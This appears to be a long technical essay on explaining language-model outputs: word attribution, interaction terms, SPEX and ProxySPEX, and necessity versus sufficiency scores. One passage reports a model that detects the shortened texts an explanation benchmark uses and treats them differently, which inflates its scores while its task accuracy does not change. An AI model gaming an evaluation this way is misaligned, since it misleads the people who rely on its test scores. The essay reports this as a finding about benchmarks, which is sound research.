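ConceptX also helped block harmful requests. Deleting the word its deletion version ranked highest reduced the success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B from 46.3% to 24.2%. The rate fell to 28.1% when the neutral version chose the word, 31.2% when TokenSHAP did, and 38.3% when the word was random. Replacing the top word with an opposite worked less well than deleting it (30.8% for the deletion version). Amara and colleagues explain that harmful nouns often have no opposite, and the random words used instead tend to leave the harmful intent intact.

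ConceptX's most favourable result comes from prompts such as "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." It ranked the gender word first or second in over half the cases, compared with fewer than 10% for TokenSHAP. But ConceptX ranks fewer words. If the concepts in this prompt are "woman", "describe", "ideal" and "CEO", a random order would put "woman" in the top two half the time. The chance is lower for longer prompts, but a fair baseline would still shuffle only the concepts, whereas the paper's random baseline ranks every token.

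### Answers that differ by one digit

A well-chosen replacement doesn't help if the output measure misses the resulting change in the answer. ConceptX compares whole responses by similarity so that a paraphrase doesn't count as a different answer, but this can also make it miss a changed number.

Suppose the prompt is "Please tell me how many letters are in the word sofa" and the model replies "The word has 4 letters." If "couch" replaces "sofa", it replies "The word has 5 letters." Without "Please", it replies "There are four letters in it." The similarities below are invented.

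| Edit | New response | Similarity to the old response | Score (1 − similarity) | Did the number change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "couch" for "sofa" | The word has 5 letters. | 0.97 | 0.03 | yes |
| "Please" deleted | There are four letters in it. | 0.80 | 0.20 | no |

"Please" scores nearly seven times as high as "sofa", although only "sofa" affects the number.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 after changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about research grants, and 0.98 after negating the sentence. Scored as one minus similarity, the harmless change would get 0.04 and the reversal 0.02. This is one example from one system for turning text into vectors, but numbers in text cause problems more widely.

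In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 such systems questions like "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers, such as one with a 20% stake and one with a 5% stake. The systems placed the correct answer closer to the question only 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The one that ConceptX uses, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 50.6% on the original set of questions. This is indirect evidence, because a system could place the two answers far apart and still fail to place the correct one closer to the question.

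*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tests similarity scores directly on measurements. All-mpnet-base-v2, the larger system that Amara and colleagues also tried, rates "2.5 meters" as more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look more alike. Across 24 systems, similarity put pairs of distances in the right order 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Systems generally considered stronger were not clearly better, so switching to one may not help.

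Amara and colleagues' sentiment results hardly changed when they switched to the larger system, but sentiment rarely depends on a digit. Their main faithfulness test wouldn't reveal the problem either. It keeps only the top-ranked words of a prompt and checks whether the response stays similar, using the same kind of similarity as the scores. A response that keeps its wording but gives a different number can still pass.

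Measures that compare exact wording have the opposite problem. For translations, Gohari Sadr and colleagues use BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. When "enhance" replaced "refine" in the instruction, "bad press" became "negative publicity" in one translation. This lowers the BLEU score even though the meaning is almost the same. For a question with a definite answer, a better measure extracts the number, name or code and compares only that, treating "4" and "four" as equal.

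Format instructions need a similar check. PIZZA, a library from the research company Leap, can delete tokens or replace them with similar ones. In Leap's example, a story about an apple in a box labelled "pencils" ends with "Answer in 1 word". The tokens "in", "1" and "word" scored 0.26 to 0.31, well above the label's 0.09, though "apple" scored highest at 0.36. GPT-3.5 gave a better answer when Leap changed the instruction, so the instruction did matter. But removing a length limit generally makes a response longer, which can produce a high score even if the content stays the same.

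*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines failures to follow such instructions. In one case, the small model Qwen3-0.6B gave the wrong output, and the word "comma" in the instruction did not count against that output, though it should have. The paper looks for the causes of these failures and does not compare replacements. None of the studies discussed here tests explanation methods on matched questions, some about a word's form and some about its meaning, which would isolate the sofa problem.

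## Words that matter only in combination

"Not bad" is mild praise, although "bad" is a criticism and "not" alone expresses no opinion. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two classifiers trained on film reviews. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence. A simpler network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had learned what "not" and "bad" mean together, while the simpler network mostly picked up negative combinations such as "movie" with "bad".

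An explanation with one number per word can't describe what DistilBERT learned. In this invented example, a classifier gives the following scores, where positive numbers mean praise.

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| The film was not bad. | 1.0 |
| The film was bad. | −2.0 |
| The film was not. | −0.5 |
| The film was. | 0 |

The leave-one-out score of "bad" is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5, so "bad" seems to count as praise. It does raise the score when "not" is in the sentence, but without "not", adding "bad" lowers the score by 2.0. The Shapley value averages these two effects and gives "bad" −0.25, which is not its effect in either case.

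The missing information is the interaction, the effect of the two words together that isn't the sum of their separate effects. The joint term measures it:

joint term = output with both − output with only the first − output with only the second + output with neither

The interaction between "not" and "bad" is 1.0 + 2.0 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.5, which is also how much "not" changes the effect of "bad" (from −2.0 to 1.5). The values for "not" alone (−0.5), "bad" alone (−2.0) and the pair (3.5) add up to the phrase's score of 1.0.

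*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) found large joint terms in a real film-review classifier. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output between the empty and the full sentence. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) tried to detect negation in an older type of network, using phrases that negation made positive, such as "isn't a bad film", or negative, such as "isn't very interesting". Interaction scores based on leave-one-out overlapped around zero for the two kinds of phrase, so they missed many negations.

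### AND, OR and XOR

The "Invoice overdue" example shows how each method combines single and joint effects. Write x = 1 if "invoice" is present and y = 1 if "overdue" is present, and 0 otherwise. Besides the AND and OR instructions, consider a third, XOR, under which the model flags a message that contains exactly one of the two words. The outputs are then:

AND = xy

OR = x + y − xy

XOR = x + y − 2xy

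The joint term is the number in front of xy. The table gives the scores when both words are present, compared with an empty message. The last row is for a model that never flags anything.

| Instruction | Output with both words | Effect of each word alone | Joint term | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
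| XOR | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Never flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Leave-one-out measures a word's effect when the other word is already there, so each word's score includes the whole joint term. In a Shapley value, a word comes last in only half of the orders, so its score includes half the joint term:

leave-one-out score = effect alone + joint term

Shapley value = effect alone + ½ × joint term

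The Shapley values are identical for AND and OR, even though AND requires both words and OR requires only one. For XOR they are zero, the same as for a model that ignores the message. They must be zero because Shapley values divide up the difference between the outputs for the full and empty messages, and XOR outputs 0 for both.

Leave-one-out gives different scores for AND, OR and XOR, but it gives OR the same scores as a model that never flags anything. Its score of −1 for XOR is also easy to misread, because it makes "invoice" look like a word that prevents flagging, when "invoice" alone would cause it. The joint term is different in all four rows. A positive value means the words' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. A negative value means it is smaller, either because one word makes the other redundant (OR) or because they cancel out (XOR).

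Janizek and colleagues demonstrated the XOR problem on a small neural network. Integrated Gradients, which calculates scores from the model's internal derivatives rather than by masking inputs, gave the same scores when both inputs were on as when both were off. Their own method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice to score each pair of inputs, and it gave a negative interaction score only when both inputs were on.

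With two words, you can find the joint term by subtracting a word's Shapley value from its leave-one-out score and doubling the result. This doesn't work with three or more words, because many different sets of joint terms produce the same two scores. A word's leave-one-out score is its effect alone plus every joint term that includes it. Its Shapley value is the same sum, but with each joint term divided by the number of words in it.

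### One pair, several joint terms

In longer texts, a pair's joint term depends on which other words are present. Suppose the model flags a message that contains at least two of the words "invoice", "overdue" and "urgent". The first two words act like AND when "urgent" is missing, giving a joint term of 1, and like OR when it is present, giving a joint term of −1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues average over such cases. Their Shapley-Taylor index adds the words in random order and calculates the pair's joint term using only the words that came before both. "Urgent" comes before both of the others in a third of the orders, so the index is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = ⅓. All three pairs get ⅓, which adds up to the full output of 1. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, treats the pair as a single unit when ordering the words. "Urgent" then comes first half the time, so the index is 0.

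Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zero a defect because this model's output depends entirely on combinations. An advantage of their index is that its terms add up to the total change. But both numbers are averages of 1 and −1, so neither shows that "urgent" reverses the relation between the other two words.

### The cost of finding combinations

A prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ masked versions and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts. Calculating every pair's joint term with the rest of the prompt in place requires running the model on the full prompt, every version with one part missing and every version with two parts missing.

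| Parts | Runs for leave-one-out | Runs for all pairs | Groups of three | All masked versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 | about 166 million | about 10³⁰¹ |

Dhamdhere and colleagues avoided most of this work by first using Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words, then calculating joint terms only among those. This shortcut can miss words that matter only in combination. Under XOR, for example, both words could score zero in the first step, and the method would then skip the pair.

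### How SPEX searches

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for combinations of words without trying them all. Its opening example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX identifies the pair as a double negative.

SPEX fits a surrogate model, as LIME and ContextCite do, but one that includes groups of parts. It doesn't use the products x and xy from above. Instead it uses Fourier terms, in which a present part counts as −1 and a missing part as +1, and the value for a group is the product of its members' values. With s for "invoice" and t for "overdue", the examples become:

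AND = ¼ − ¼s − ¼t + ¼st

OR = ¾ − ¼s − ¼t − ¼st

XOR = ½ − ½st

In these formulas, the joint term is four times the number in front of st. Kang and colleagues prefer the Fourier form because it keeps small errors in the model's outputs small, while calculating joint terms directly can amplify them.

Finding the large Fourier terms with relatively few runs requires assuming that nearly all of the 2ⁿ terms are close to zero, which Kang and colleagues call sparsity, and that each large term involves only a few parts. Their settings suit groups of up to about five parts.

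The search then works as follows:

1. SPEX picks eight random sets of parts and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. From the outputs it can calculate 256 sums, and every Fourier term contributes to one of them. If large terms are rare, many of the sums contain only one.
2. To identify the term, SPEX runs the 256 masks again after flipping certain parts, so that masked parts become visible and visible parts become masked. A term changes sign if the flip affects an odd number of its parts. Flipping "never" reverses the sign of the pair "never" and "fails", and flipping both words leaves it unchanged.
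3. SPEX repeats this with several dozen different flips. The resulting pattern of sign changes identifies the group. The flips follow an error-correcting code from digital communications (a BCH code), so SPEX can still read the pattern when smaller terms disturb some of the signs.
4. SPEX subtracts each term it has found. Where a sum contained two large terms, this may leave only one, which SPEX can then identify. It does all of this with three independent sets of 256 masks and continues until it finds no more terms.

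With these settings, a prompt of 93 to 215 parts takes 31,488 runs, and one of 974 to 1,992 parts takes 43,008. This is far more than leave-one-out needs, but it grows slowly with prompt length. The computation after the runs grows roughly as s × d × n, where s is the number of large terms, d is the size of the largest group, and n is the number of parts. Earlier methods list every group, so their computation grows as nᵈ, which in practice limited them to about 20 parts.

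### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three kinds of text. In the first, DistilBERT rated 160 film reviews of 8 to about 2,000 words. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B answered 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. They masked sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting. They replaced masked parts with a symbol for unknown words.

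Their measure of faithfulness is how well the surrogate predicts the model's output on 10,000 new random masks, each of which hides about half the parts:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the surrogate) / (variance of the model's output)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means prediction no better than always guessing the average. On the two-word examples, the best formula without a joint term reaches 0.67 for AND and OR and 0 for XOR.

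| Text | SPEX | Best method for single parts | Best earlier method for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | too slow |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
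| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too slow |

SPEX beat the methods for single parts at every length, which is good evidence that combinations matter in these tasks. Its advantage over earlier methods for groups is mainly speed, since a method that lists all groups of up to three did better on HotpotQA contexts of 16 to 31 sentences. Its perfect result on the shortest reviews is less impressive than it looks, because a text of up to 14 words has at most 16,384 masked versions, and one could try them all with fewer runs than SPEX's budget.

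SPEX used an average of only 82 terms for the longest reviews, fewer than one for every ten words. An R² of 0.71 leaves 29% of the variation unexplained. Like a ContextCite weight, this R² describes prompts with much of their text removed, not the prompt the user wrote.

For one HotpotQA question with a 128-sentence context, the group of three sentences that SPEX found most important was the same three that people had marked as necessary for the answer. This match is encouraging evidence that the explanation is plausible to people, but it is not evidence that those sentences drove the model's answer.

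### The trolley and the lever

One combination that SPEX found may explain a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the people and pulling the lever might cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model had to say whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The correct answer is true, but GPT-4o mini answered false 92.1% of the time.

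Kang and colleagues measured the model's output as the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". Shapley values attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, they found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". They suggest the model may have matched the prompt to the famous trolley problem and given that problem's usual answer.

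The explanation is plausible, and the four-word group supports it better than two separate scores for "trolley" do, but it is still an interpretation. A direct test would be to retell the story with a cart and a switch and check whether the model makes the mistake less often.

They did test a related explanation on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, while the Shapley values around "pulling" and "lever" were positive. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a reason not to pull the lever. SPEX's negative scores therefore had the correct sign, at least for the sentence as a whole.

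### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by adding an assumption called hierarchy, which is that if a group of parts has a large Fourier term, smaller groups within it usually do too.

To test this, they used SPEX to find the largest terms for 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They removed one part at a time from each large term and checked whether the remaining group was also among the largest terms. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. The models were DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with captions, so this is only indirect evidence about models that write answers.

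ProxySPEX runs the language model with random masks and trains a proxy, a substitute that takes less compute to run, to predict the outputs. The proxy is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree checks one part of the input at a time, for example whether "never" is present and, if so, whether "fails" is too. ProxySPEX calculates the Fourier terms of these trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked this.

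On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the runs. The whole calculation was about three times faster than SPEX's with DistilBERT and five times faster with CLIP. Butler and colleagues tried between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n runs. For a review of 300 words, that is roughly 4,900 to 19,700 runs, and the lower number is 16 times as many as leave-one-out uses.

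The ProxySPEX paper also compares its method with LASSO, the regression ContextCite uses. With more runs, LASSO's R² soon stopped improving, while ProxySPEX's continued to rise. Removing the parts ProxySPEX ranked as most influential changed the output over 20% more than removing those LASSO ranked highest. The results on HotpotQA and DROP are harder to interpret because the main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters and the appendix names one with 3 billion.

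Hierarchy holds for AND and OR, where the terms for s and t are as large as the term for the pair, but fails for XOR, where only the pair has a term. For XOR, splitting a tree on "invoice" first gives no information, because the output averages ½ whether the word is present or not. The tree-fitting procedure therefore has no basis for choosing that split and may never find the pair.

Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by testing the trees on an artificial function made of ten random groups of five parts, with no terms for smaller groups. The trees did poorly. ProxySPEX needs fewer runs than SPEX, which doesn't assume hierarchy, partly because it gives up on finding combinations whose parts have no effect in smaller groups.

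### The replacement and the output measure

A joint term depends on the replacement even more than a leave-one-out score does, because three of the four outputs in the formula come from altered text. The table repeats the "not bad" example with two other sets of replacements. All the numbers are invented, and the full sentence scores 1.0 throughout.

| Replacements | "Not" replaced | "Bad" replaced | Both replaced | Joint term |
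|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | "was bad": −2.0 | "was not": −0.5 | "was": 0 | 3.5 |
| "quite" for "not", "long" for "bad" | "was quite bad": −2.0 | "was not long": 0.5 | "was quite long": −0.5 | 2.0 |
| "very" for "not", "good" for "bad" | "was very bad": −3.0 | "was not good": −1.5 | "was very good": 3.0 | 8.5 |

Each of the three joint terms is correct for its replacement. A gap can be filled independently of the surrounding text or with what that text makes likely. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods give the same Shapley values only if the features are statistically independent. Words in a sentence are not independent, so the choice of method affects their Shapley values and also the joint terms, which are computed from the same masked outputs.

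Whether two sentences interact can depend on the output measure, so a claim that they do is incomplete unless it states the scale. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.1 with neither sentence, 0.2 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.6 with both. In probabilities, the joint term is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. In log-probabilities, it is log 0.6 − log 0.2 − log 0.3 + log 0.1 = 0, because the first sentence doubles the probability whether or not the second is there.

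Masking also doesn't test word order. In an experiment on artificial sentences in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022), "not" reversed the sentiment only when it came before "bad". A joint term for the two words shows that they work together, but not that their order matters.

### When too many combinations matter

SPEX can fail if many terms are large, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a prompt has 100 parts and every pair interacts about equally strongly. The 4,950 pair terms would share 256 sums, about 19 in each, so no single term would stand out and SPEX couldn't read the pattern of signs.

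Sparsity also depends on how the terms are written. If an answer requires ten sentences together, the product form needs only one term, the product of all ten. The Fourier form needs 1,024 terms of equal size, one for every subset of the ten sentences. A random mask that hides half the text also leaves all ten sentences visible only once in 1,024 runs on average. A rule that is simple for a person to state ("all ten are required") can therefore be very hard for SPEX to find.

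This might be part of the reason for the low R² on DROP, where a question about a total can depend on every number in a passage. But interactions among larger groups or too few runs could also lower R², and R² doesn't distinguish between these causes. Whatever the cause, when the surrogate predicts new masked outputs poorly, the combinations it lists may not be the ones that matter to the model.

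*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (AIhub, 2026) still describes exhaustive search as computationally infeasible. The developers' experiments used GPT-4o mini and models of at most about 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the combinations in much larger models are as sparse. A high R² also can't confirm that a particular combination is the right one. Confirming that requires a model with a word pair planted in advance.

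## A word that is needed and a word that is enough

A hate-speech detector should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate oranges" or "I live with two women". For such a detector, the word "women" is needed to trigger the flag but is not enough on its own. A single importance score can't represent both facts, so *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) gives every word two scores, one for necessity and one for sufficiency.

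### Estimating the two scores

To score "women" in "I hate women", their method takes three steps:

1. It masks random sets of words. For necessity, the sets always include "women". For sufficiency, they never do.
2. GPT-2, a language model, fills each gap with one to seven tokens.
3. The classifier judges each new sentence. Necessity is the share of new sentences for which the verdict changes, and sufficiency is the share for which it stays the same (minus a baseline).

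Balkır and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 130,000 online posts that annotators had labelled as neutral. A model trained on all kinds of posts might add an insult to text containing "women", which the classifier would rightly flag. "Women" would then seem sufficient for the flag, even though the insult GPT-2 added had caused it.

The shares are weighted. A sentence with k masked words counts 1/k towards necessity, because any of the k words could have caused the change, so a word can have a positive necessity score without being needed in the strict sense. For example, under the OR instruction, replacing "invoice" in "Invoice overdue" with an irrelevant word (weight 1) doesn't change the verdict, but replacing both words (weight ½) does. If the method draws each set of words to mask equally often, the necessity of "invoice" is ½ / (1 + ½) = ⅓, although its leave-one-out score is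 0. Its sufficiency is 1. Under the AND instruction, its necessity is 1 and its sufficiency is 0.

### What the scores revealed about identity terms

Balkır and colleagues trained six classifiers on three datasets, labelling each dataset once for hate speech and once for abusive language in general. The table shows how one of the hate-speech classifiers handled two sentences that differ by one word.

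| Sentence | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| These women disgust me so much. | women | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| | disgust | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| These Muslims disgust me so much. | Muslims | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | disgust | 0.20 | 0.33 |

In the first sentence, the classifier needed both words, much as it should. In the second, "Muslims" was enough by itself, and "disgust" hardly mattered.

A classifier that reacts to "Muslims" alone should also flag harmless sentences about Muslims. To check this, Balkır and colleagues averaged the scores over hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of handwritten test cases. They compared each classifier's averages with the share of neutral or friendly sentences about the same group that it flagged. The table shows four of the six classifiers, each named after the creators of its training data.

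| Classifier | Group | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | women | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | women | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |
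| Vidgen, hate | Muslims | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |

Across all twelve pairs of classifier and group, sufficiency predicts the false alarms well. Where sufficiency was below 0.35, the classifiers flagged 2% of the harmless sentences. Between 0.41 and 0.71 they flagged 22% to 42%, and at 0.74 or more, 78% to 96%. Necessity doesn't predict the false alarms, since a necessity of 0.82 occurs with both the lowest rate and the highest. The evidence is limited to two groups and short template sentences.

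The Founta abuse classifier combines high sufficiency for "Muslims" (0.82) with the lowest necessity of the six (0.65). It flagged most harmless sentences about Muslims, 72% of abusive sentences aimed at individuals, such as "You make me sick", and 37% of those aimed at objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Either the group's name or hostile language could trigger it, roughly as under OR. A classifier trained to find abuse should flag abuse of individuals, so low necessity is desirable here, but flagging hostility toward objects is harder to justify.

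Single scores did not reflect these differences. SHAP, a standard tool for estimating Shapley values, gave "Muslims" similar scores in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the Davidson classifier flagged 22%.

Necessity scores also depended on what replaced the removed words. All twelve fell when a mask symbol filled the gaps instead of GPT-2's words, and the score for "Muslims" in the Founta abuse classifier dropped from 0.65 to 0.36. The twelve sufficiency scores stayed within 0.01 of the originals, which is surprisingly close for such a different replacement, so they may not have been recalculated.

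### Deleting everything that isn't needed

Input reduction deletes the least important word, rescores the rest, and repeats for as long as the answer stays the same. One might expect the remaining words to be the ones the model used.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) applies input reduction to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Only the question is shortened, and the passage is left intact. One passage says that Tesla used Astor's money to fund his Colorado Springs experiments. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction shortened the question to "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

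The reduced questions averaged 2.3 words. When people answered from them instead of the full questions, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7. When they chose between a reduced question and a randomly shortened one, they preferred the reduced question only 54% of the time.

Removing even one word can make a question ambiguous. The passage for "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" names one practice site for the Broncos and another for the Panthers, yet "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model neglects "Broncos", so the word's low score correctly reflects a fault in the model. They attribute the problem to overconfidence, because models are not trained to be unsure about nonsense. Training the model to be uncertain about the remnants of shortened questions lengthened those remnants from 2.3 to 5.0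 words without making it less accurate on normal questions.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubt that overconfidence is the whole explanation. The confidence of pretrained models such as BERT usually matches their accuracy more closely, yet their remnants were just as short, and BERT was more confident on the remnant than on the full question in 85% of cases. Remnants from two models trained from different random starting points overlapped by 57%, compared with 14% for randomly chosen words. Models also did fairly well on remnants made by models trained on other datasets. When the researchers penalized confidence on remnants, performance on unfamiliar datasets fell by 2.7 points on average. They suggest that remnants contain useful signals that people don't recognise.

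The remaining words may carry a useful signal without being what produced the original answer. In SQuAD, 40% of the questions were reduced to nothing, so the passage alone was enough to get the same answer. This doesn't show that the model ignored the question when it had one.

A word can be enough in the sense that the model keeps its answer when the other words are deleted or, more strictly, when they are replaced. "Did" is enough in the first sense. It can't be enough in the second, because "How much did Astor invest?" also contains "did" and has a different answer, and a model that gave one answer to every such question would not have reached its 77% accuracy. "Muslims" was enough in the stricter sense, since the classifier kept flagging sentences in which GPT-2 had rewritten the other words.

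So the remnant shows what the model does with an odd input, but finding out what drove the original answer takes a different experiment. For the Broncos question, one could replace "Broncos" with "Panthers". If the answer changes to the Panthers' practice site, the model uses the team's name and just happens to give the Broncos' site when the name is missing. If the answer stays the same, Feng and colleagues' diagnosis is correct.

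Which words remain also depends on the order of deletion. In another of their examples, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was deleted.

### Two test scores that disagree

Researchers use the same pair of ideas to grade explanations. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets in which people have highlighted the evidence for each label, propose two measures. Write f for the probability of the model's original verdict and r for the words that an explanation selects:

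comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without r)

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means the verdict needed the selected words. Low sufficiency is good, because it means the selected words were enough. (Balkır and colleagues' sufficiency runs the other way, with 1 meaning enough.)

The two measures can rank explanations in opposite order. Suppose a model flags any message that contains both "invoice" and "overdue", or both "account" and "suspended". The message is "Invoice overdue, account suspended".

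| Selected words | f(r alone) | f(text without r) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoice, overdue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| invoice, account | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| all four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sufficiency ranks "invoice, overdue" highest because this pair is enough on its own to flag the message. Comprehensiveness ranks "invoice, account" highest because removing these words takes one from each pair, leaving neither pair complete. Selecting the whole message scores perfectly on both measures but explains nothing, so explanations should be the same length to be compared fairly.

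The formulas also imply that the sufficiency of an explanation equals the comprehensiveness of the words it leaves out, since both are the drop in f when those words are removed. This helps to explain a finding in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025), which tested four small language models on six datasets where people had marked the words that justified each label. Marked words with better sufficiency were not easier for a model to learn to pick out, and training a model to attend to them did not improve its classifications more. Both results count against the idea that sufficiency measures how informative the marked words are. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency captures the influence of the surrounding context, and they rename it contextual impact.

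In one of their examples, people had marked "the greatest family-oriented" in a film review. The model was more confident that the review was positive when it saw only these words than when it saw the whole text, which makes sufficiency negative. The other words had lowered its confidence. Similarly, a sufficiency of zero could mean that the other words had no effect, or that their effects cancelled out.

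A model's explanation scores can also improve without its explanations getting better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a procedure that detects the shortened texts used in the test, so the model can treat them differently from full texts. On a set of yes/no questions, this raised the comprehensiveness score of one explanation method from 0.03 to 0.73, while the model's F1 score on the task stayed at 58.4.

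### The same tests on generated text

Generated text has no single verdict to track. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) choose one sentence of a response and ask which prompt sentences it depends on. They run the model once with only the selected prompt sentences and once without them. Another model rates, from 0 to 1, how strongly each new response implies the original sentence. They subtract the second rating from the first and call the result the faithfulness gap.

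Their prompts list facts about a person, and the model writes a biography from them. The table shows the results when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the biographies. ESCI is their own method, a small network trained to predict which prompt sentences matter. Three of the explanations come from asking language models to rate the prompt sentences.

| Source of the explanation | Rating with only the selection (high is good) | Rating without the selection (low is good) | Gap |
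|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked | 0.625 | 0.505 | 0.120 |
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 |
| Gemma 2 9B, asked | 0.506 | 0.422 | 0.083 |
| Llama itself, asked | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 |
| Random selection | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 |

LIME was best at finding sentences that were enough, and Gemma's ratings were best at finding sentences that were needed. The gap between the two scores favoured LIME. When Gemma wrote the biographies instead, LIME again scored better than Gemma's ratings on the first test (0.839 to 0.714) and worse on the second (0.589 to 0.425, where lower is better), but the gap now favoured Gemma's ratings, 0.289 to 0.250.

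Without the sentences that Gemma selected, Llama's new biographies still scored 0.422 for implying the original sentence. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to the model's memory, which can supply plausible text. The results also depend on how the output is measured. Selecting the facts whose wording matched the response produced a smaller gap than ESCI on the implication rating (0.060 against 0.108) but a far larger one on text similarity (0.240 against 0.023).

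### One score, two scores or a list

Rezaee and colleagues' gap is one way to combine necessity and sufficiency. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) offers another that lets the user adjust the balance. It argues that each alone gives an incomplete picture, and that intermediate settings reveal sets of important features that either would miss. A combined score suits someone who cares about both and has to choose one short excerpt or one explanation method.

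Blending the two scores loses too much information to explain a particular answer. In the four-word message, "invoice, overdue" has a gap of 1 − 1 = 0 and "invoice, account" has a gap of 0 − 0 = 0. They get the same score even though one selection is enough but not needed and the other is needed but not enough.

Separate scores for necessity and sufficiency keep this information. Someone editing a prompt can use the necessity score to see whether changing a word would change the answer. The sufficiency score, measured while varying the rest of the text, can be used to check a classifier for bias, since it shows whether a word triggers the verdict wherever it appears. But scores for single words don't show which words belong together. In the four-word message, all four words would get the same necessity score and the same sufficiency score, so nothing would indicate that "invoice" goes with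 "overdue".

A list of minimal sufficient sets does show this. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) presents LENS, a method that searches for sets of features that produce the verdict with at least a chosen probability and contain no smaller set that does. For the four-word message, it would list "invoice, overdue" and "account, suspended".

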